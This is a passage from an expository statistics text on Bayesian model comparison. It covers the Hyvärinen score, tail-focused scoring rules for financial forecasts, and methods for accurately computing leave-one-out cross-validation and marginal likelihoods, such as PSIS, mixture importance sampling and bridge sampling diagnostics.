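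In one example, the data are normal with mean 4 and variance 3. The first model estimates the mean and fixes the variance at 1, while the second fixes the mean at 0 and estimates the variance, with the estimate converging to 19.

| Model | KL divergence | Hyvärinen divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 4, variance 1 | 0.45 | 1.33 |
| Mean 0, variance 19 | 0.92 | 0.28 |

The Bayes factor favours the first model, while the Hyvärinen score favours the second. The first model has the right centre but is too narrow, so its log density is three times as steep as the true one, and the Hyvärinen score penalises this heavily. The second model's central forecast is wrong by 4, more than twice the standard deviation of the data. Few forecasters would choose the second model, so the Hyvärinen score's insensitivity to the prior does not make it a good measure of predictive performance in general.

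The score's total also depends on the order of the observations, even when the order has no meaning, so Shao and colleagues suggest averaging over several orders. Scoring the whole data set at once would avoid this, but that version does not generally select the true model. Dawid and Musio also note that transforming the data can change the comparison, which does not happen with the log score. Forecasts of counts and categories have no slopes, so they need a modified score, which *A Note on Bayesian Model Selection for Discrete Data* (2017) and Shao and colleagues provide. If vague priors are the only concern, LOO with the log score is often simpler, because each forecast already uses nearly all the data.

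### Scores focused on the outcomes that matter

An investor who cares mainly about large losses can compare models with a censored score. If the return falls in the chosen tail, the model receives the log of the density it gave to that return. On any other day, it receives the log of the probability it gave to the return staying out of the tail. These other days are included because scoring only the days with large losses would reward a model that predicts a crash every day.

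Loaiza-Maya, Martin and Frazier (2019), in *Focused Bayesian Prediction*, used such scores to assess forecasts of daily returns on the S&P 500 stock index and a US dollar index. They forecast the last 2,000 of 4,000 days in each series, one day ahead. The table compares a GARCH model with a weighted mixture of models, after ordinary Bayesian updating. The values are average daily scores, and higher is better.

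| Series and score | GARCH | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, log score | −2.1257 | −2.1261 |
| S&P 500, lowest 10% of returns | −0.4251 | −0.4239 |
| S&P 500, highest 10% of returns | −0.3573 | −0.3586 |
| Dollar index, log score | −0.1798 | −0.1859 |
| Dollar index, lowest 10% | −0.2484 | −0.2559 |
| Dollar index, highest 10% | −0.2660 | −0.2616 |

GARCH has the better log score in both series, but the mixture does better on large falls in the S&P 500 and large rises in the dollar. The S&P differences are tiny. Over 2,000 days, GARCH leads by a total of 0.8 on the log score, and the mixture leads by 2.4 in the lower tail. Without standard errors, these reversals could be due to luck. The dollar differences are larger, with GARCH ahead by 12 on the log score and the mixture ahead by 9 in the upper tail. A simpler ARCH model, in which volatility depends only on the previous day's return,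 is clearly worse for the S&P 500 on every score.

Loaiza-Maya and colleagues mainly propose using the chosen score for fitting as well. Their method is the loss-based updating of Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, with the negative of the total score as the loss.

Focusing helped the worst model, ARCH, the most. Focusing on the lowest 10% of S&P returns improved ARCH's score there from −0.4975 to −0.4661. GARCH's score improved only from −0.4251 to −0.4213, and the mixture's became slightly worse. Switching from ARCH to GARCH while keeping ordinary updating therefore improved the score more than focusing ARCH did.

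They also fitted a standard forecasting model to 23,000 annual series from the M4 forecasting competition, using a score for prediction intervals that the competition used. The forecasts almost always scored better than those from the same model fitted by maximum likelihood.

Fitting a model to the wrong outcomes can make its forecasts much worse for the outcomes that matter. In a simulation with a misspecified GARCH model, switching from ordinary Bayesian updating to fitting the highest 10% of returns raised the score in that tail from −0.2747 to −0.2347, but lowered the score for the lowest 10% from −0.3941 to −1.4544. An investor worried about losses would have been much better off with ordinary updating.

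## Tests of the numerical computation

Even a sound criterion can be computed inaccurately. The coin examples had exact formulas, but for most models the analyst has only a few thousand posterior draws, usually from an algorithm called Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). Replacing an integral with an average over these draws causes Monte Carlo error, which varies between runs on the same data. Observations that the model fits badly are the hardest to score accurately, because their scores depend on parameter values that the draws rarely include.

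### Reweighting the posterior draws

As the comparison of WAIC with LOO showed, the LOO forecast for observation i is one over the posterior average of 1/p(yᵢ | θ). The analyst can estimate that average without refitting the model by importance sampling, which gives each of S draws θₛ from the full posterior the weight 1/p(yᵢ | θₛ). The estimate is unstable because the draws that make yᵢ least probable get the largest weights. Such draws are rare, and one or two can dominate the sum.

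The estimate of a LOO term can be badly wrong, as in the earlier regression with a flat prior and a known error variance. One observation had a leverage of 0.8 and lay 2 units from its fitted value, and its exact LOO term was −10.80. Leaving it out shifts the posterior for the fitted value by 8 units, or 8.9 of the full posterior's standard deviations. The most extreme of 4,000 independent draws in that direction is usually only about 3.6 standard deviations from the centre, so the estimate is typically about −6, which is far too optimistic.

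Pareto smoothed importance sampling (PSIS) makes the weights more stable and checks whether they can be relied on. For each observation, the steps are:

1. Compute the weight 1/p(yᵢ | θₛ) for every draw.
2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for the upper tail of a distribution, to the largest weights. The original version used the largest 20%. The current one uses at most 3√S weights, or about 190 of 4,000.
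3. Replace these weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, so that no single draw has an arbitrary influence.
4. Average p(yᵢ | θₛ) over the draws with the new weights.

The fitted distribution has a shape parameter k, which measures how heavy the tail is. The raw weights have a finite variance if k is below 0.5. If k is between 0.5 and 1, the variance is infinite but the mean exists, so the estimate converges slowly. Above 1, the mean does not exist. In practice, Vehtari and colleagues found that PSIS performed well for values of k up to about 0.7. For higher values, they recommend refitting the model without the affected observation, using K-fold cross-validation if there are many such observations, or choosing a more robust model.

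In the regression example, the theoretical k equals the leverage, so the variance is infinite when the leverage is 0.5 or more. The k estimated from a few thousand draws can be higher than the theoretical k if the observation is far from its fitted value.

### PSIS compared with WAIC

Vehtari and colleagues compared the approximations with exact LOO on seven models, repeating each computation 100 times with 4,000 draws. The table gives the root mean square error in the total log score.

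| Model | PSIS | PSIS, with refits where k > 0.7 | WAIC | Tenfold cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight schools | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.40 | – |
| Chemical plant, normal errors | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 1.34 |
| Chemical plant, Student's t errors | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.01 |
| Enzyme reaction | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.46 | – |
| Leukaemia survival | 1.33 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 1.62 |
| Leukaemia survival, log cell count | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 1.40 |
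| Radon in houses | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1.30 | 2.87 |

PSIS was at least as accurate as WAIC on every model. It took less than 5 seconds on the radon data, where exact LOO had been so slow. Quadrupling the number of draws reduced PSIS's error on these data from 0.34 to 0.18, while WAIC's error stayed at 1.30. WAIC's error is mostly bias towards the score on the fitted data. Vehtari and colleagues suggest distrusting WAIC if the log likelihood of any single observation has a posterior variance above 0.4.

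One leukaemia patient had a k above 1, so drawing more samples from the full posterior would not have made that patient's term converge. Refitting the model once without that patient reduced the total error from 1.33 to 0.11. Replacing the white blood cell count with its logarithm also solved most of the problem. A high k can therefore indicate an observation that is surprising under the model, as well as a numerical problem.

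### Sampling from a mixture

Luca Silva and Giacomo Zanella proposed a different remedy in 2024, mixture importance sampling. The full posterior can be far from the posterior without a particular observation, so they draw from a mixture of all the leave-one-out posteriors instead:

q(θ) ∝ p(θ | y) Σⱼ 1/p(yⱼ | θ)

For observation i, each draw θ has weight [1/p(yᵢ | θ)] / Σⱼ 1/p(yⱼ | θ), which is that observation's share of the summed inverse likelihoods. A share cannot exceed one, so the extreme weights disappear. The method needs only one additional MCMC run, however many observations there are.

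The mixture weights each observation in proportion to 1/p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ), so observations that are harder to predict get more weight. For the ten coin tosses, each of the three tails gets 16.7% of the weight and each of the seven heads gets 7.1%. When some observations are much harder to predict than the rest, a few can get most of the weight. In a model of the sleep study, Vehtari and Bockting found that one observation got 99.8%. They propose a balanced version, which multiplies each term in the sum by the PSIS estimate of p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ). In the sleep example, this gave every observation between 0.65% and 1.45% of the weight and reduced the error from 4.4 to 0.5.

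### Repeating each computation 100 times

Silva and Zanella gave no estimate of their method's Monte Carlo error, and the usual checks for PSIS look at one observation at a time. In November 2026, Vehtari and Bockting gave every method an estimate of the error in the total score, computed from a single run:

predicted error² = (Monte Carlo standard error)² + (predicted bias)²

The bias arises because the logarithm of a noisy average is too low on average, by about half the squared relative error of that average. Refitting takes the logarithm of an average likelihood, so its bias is downward, while PSIS takes minus the logarithm of an average weight, so its bias is upward. The standard error for PSIS must also account for all observations sharing the same draws. In cases where PSIS was reliable, Vehtari and Bockting found that its 95% intervals contained the error in 94% of runs when they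 accounted for this sharing and in 81% when they ignored it.

Each method also has a rule for deciding whether to trust a run:

| Method | Extra MCMC runs | When to trust the result |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting | One per observation or group | Predicted error below 1 |
| PSIS | None | Predicted error below 1 and every k at most 0.7 |
| Mixture sampling, ordinary or balanced | One | Predicted error below 1, after checking that the run has converged |
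| Cross-validation bridge | Same as refitting | For every observation or group, an error below 0.3 and enough overlap between the posteriors with and without it |

Their new method, the cross-validation bridge, combines the draws from each refit with those from the full posterior, which ordinary refitting ignores. They used it to compute most of the reference values, using four times as many draws and averaging over 100 runs.

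The tests covered 37 combinations of a model and a data set, 19 that leave out single observations and 18 that leave out groups. Each method ran 100 times on each combination it was applied to, with 4,000 draws per run. Thirteen of the combinations used models with the group-specific parameters integrated out, and the other 24 used the models as written.

### Refitting is not always exact

Earlier studies treated refitting as exact. It was accurate for 18 of the 24 models as written, with a root mean square error below 1. The large failures had three causes:

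- **A model that is too narrow for some observations.** The average error was −17 for a Poisson model of the cockroach data and −78 for another Poisson regression.
- **Many small biases.** Leaving out each of 316 people in turn gave an error of −5, or only about −0.016 per person.
- **Influential groups.** Two models of pupil size, with up to 120 measurements per person, had errors of about −48.

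The regression example also shows why refitting can fail. When the analyst leaves out the observation with a leverage of 0.8, the parameter values that matter most for predicting it lie four standard deviations from the centre of the new posterior. With 4,000 independent draws, the typical result is about −12 instead of −10.80. Adding draws may reduce the error only slowly. For the worst of the Poisson models, quadrupling the number of draws reduced it from −78 to −69.

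The trust rule rejected every run in which refitting had one of these large errors. It was also too strict for two models, rejecting nearly all their runs even though refitting was accurate.

### How the faster methods performed

PSIS had a root mean square error below 1 in 14 of 35 combinations, and mixture sampling did in 18. Vehtari and Bockting deliberately chose difficult cases, so these counts do not measure how often the methods fail in ordinary use.

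PSIS was reliable when every k was at most 0.7. When any k was higher, its predicted bias was usually 4 to 17 times too small. In six cases the predicted error was below 1 while the actual error was between 1.1 and 3.4, and only the check on k detected the problem. The check also rejected some accurate results. For a negative binomial model of the cockroach data, the error was 0.33, but only 11% of runs passed.

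The rule for mixture sampling rejected almost every bad run. But when Vehtari and Bockting left out all of a person's observations from the sleep study and integrated out that person's parameters, 44 of the 91 runs that passed had an error above 1. Balancing reduced the error in 27 of 36 combinations, but it added noise when the observations were already about equally hard to predict. Using more draws removed this noise.

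They also tested moment matching, which shifts and rescales the draws to bring them closer to the leave-one-out posterior. It often lowered k without improving the estimate. In one case it reduced the error from 61 to 1.3, but in another it raised the error from 2.2 to 3.7. They therefore use it only to check PSIS results.

Their recommended workflow starts with the cheapest method and stops at the first result that passes:

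1. Fit the model to all the data and compute PSIS.
2. If fewer than 8% of the observations have a k above 0.7, use moment matching as a check. Accept the PSIS result if matching brings each of those values to 0.7 or below and the predicted error is under 1.
3. Run balanced mixture sampling and check that it has converged.
4. If the model has parameters specific to each group, integrate them out where feasible and repeat PSIS or balanced mixture sampling.
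5. Refit the model for every observation or group, and compute the cross-validation bridge from the same draws.

A score does not need to be accurate when the models being compared are far apart. Refitting, PSIS and ordinary mixture sampling all failed on the Poisson model of the cockroach data, with errors of about 17, 21 and 84. None of these errors would change the ranking, because the Poisson model was 4,633 behind the best model in the comparison by Sivula and colleagues. Even an error of 1 is large, however, when two models differ by only 2.

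### Leaving out whole groups

Importance sampling is less reliable for whole groups, because leaving one out greatly changes the posterior for that group's own parameters. *Approximating leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (Riha, 2025) illustrates this with 20 people from the verbal-aggression study. Every k was below 0.7 when PSIS left out single answers, but when it left out whole people, all 20 values were above 0.7 and half were above 1.

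The remedy is to integrate out the left-out person's parameters before computing the weights, so that the weights depend only on parameters that everyone shares. With this change, PSIS gave a total score of −400.6 or −400.9, depending on how Riha computed the integral, compared with −401.4 from refitting.

The best way to compute the integral depends on how many parameters each person has. In *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*, Jedhoff, Riha and colleagues compared methods on all 316 people. With three parameters per person, drawing the parameters from their population distribution and averaging the likelihood was accurate and took the least computation. With seven, this method failed, and the Laplace approximation, which replaces the function inside the integral with a normal curve around its peak, was the best choice.

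For all but one of the grouped models that Vehtari and Bockting tested, the bias of PSIS was between 7 and 340 without integration and at most 0.38 with it. But the diagnostics cannot detect an error in the integral itself, because the same error occurs in every draw and every run. With an uncorrected Laplace approximation, the score for the verbal-aggression data was too low by 22, yet every run passed the diagnostics. Mixture sampling with the same approximation had the same bias, so agreement between the two methods did not show that the score was correct. Vehtari and Bockting recommend correcting the Laplace approximation with importance sampling.

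### Computing the marginal likelihood

Averaging the likelihood over draws from the prior, the obvious way to compute a marginal likelihood, seldom works with many parameters. If the data narrow each of ten parameters to a tenth of its prior range, only about one prior draw in 10 billion falls within all ten narrowed ranges. Posterior draws do fall there, but MCMC produces them without computing the marginal likelihood, which is the constant that makes the posterior integrate to one.

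Bridge sampling finds the constant by comparing the posterior with a distribution g whose constant is known, usually a normal distribution fitted to half of the posterior draws. Let Z be the marginal likelihood and r(θ) the likelihood times the prior, divided by g(θ). With equal numbers of draws from g and from the other half of the posterior draws,

Z = average over draws from g of [r/(r + Z)] ÷ average over posterior draws of [1/(r + Z)]

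Since Z appears on both sides of the equation, the computer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the value settles. The method is more stable than ordinary importance sampling because no term in either average can become arbitrarily large, but it still fails if g and the posterior hardly overlap.

Micaletto and Vehtari (2025), in *Bridge Sampling Diagnostics*, estimate the error of log Z from the relative variances of the two averages:

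standard error of log Z = √log(1 + V₁ + V₂)

Each V is the variance of an average divided by the square of that average, adjusted for the correlation between successive MCMC draws. If one draw dominates an average, its V is about 1 and cannot go much higher. The reported error therefore never exceeds about √log 3 = 1.05, however wrong the estimate is. For one 933-parameter model of US state votes, the reported error was about 1.0, but the estimates from repeated runs had a standard deviation of 4.8.

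To find out when the reported error is reliable, they tested it on simulated regressions and 42 posteriors from real models, with up to 1,006 parameters. The 95% intervals contained the reference value in 93% to 98% of runs when the reported error was below 0.3, but in only 18% to 44% when it was close to 1. They therefore recommend trusting an estimate only if its reported error is below 0.3.

Even if each model's log marginal likelihood has a standard error of 0.3, the log Bayes factor has a standard error of 0.42 when the two errors are independent. A computed Bayes factor of 10 is then compatible, within two standard errors, with values from about 4 to 23.

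A better choice of g makes the reported error much more reliable. The usual g is a normal distribution with a covariance estimated from the draws alone. Micaletto and Vehtari combine the draws with the slope of the log posterior at each one. With 4,000 draws, the usual version's actual error was more than twice the reported error for 11 of 40 models, and up to 50 times as large. It produced no estimate for the 41st model. With the new version, the actual error was at most 1.3 times the reported error for all 41 models. A single normal distribution may be a poor match for a posterior with several well-separated peaks, whatever its covariance, and *Bridge Sampling Diagnostics* includes only one such posterior.

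*Overlap, Not Moments* (2026) adds further theory for finite numbers of draws. It also gives an algorithm that reports a Monte Carlo error and recomputes a diagnostic after leaving out blocks of draws.

### Monte Carlo error and limited data

If the quantities being averaged have finite variance, Monte Carlo error shrinks in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of draws, so four times as many draws halve it. More draws do not reduce the standard error of a LOO difference, which comes from the limited number of observations.

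Vehtari and colleagues compared models of the radon data with and without the uranium level of each county's soil. Including uranium improved LOO by 10.2, with a standard error of 5.1. A Monte Carlo error of 1 in that difference would raise the combined uncertainty only to 5.2. Eliminating Monte Carlo error would not reduce the uncertainty below 5.1, because the data cover only 919 houses.

The odds of 11 million to 1 between two equally wrong models of a fair coin also contained no Monte Carlo error. In a small sample, exact computation does not always give the most accurate estimate. When Vehtari and colleagues simulated data for eight schools whose effects varied moderately, PSIS and WAIC came closer to the models' actual predictive performance than exact LOO did, because they varied less from one data set to the next.
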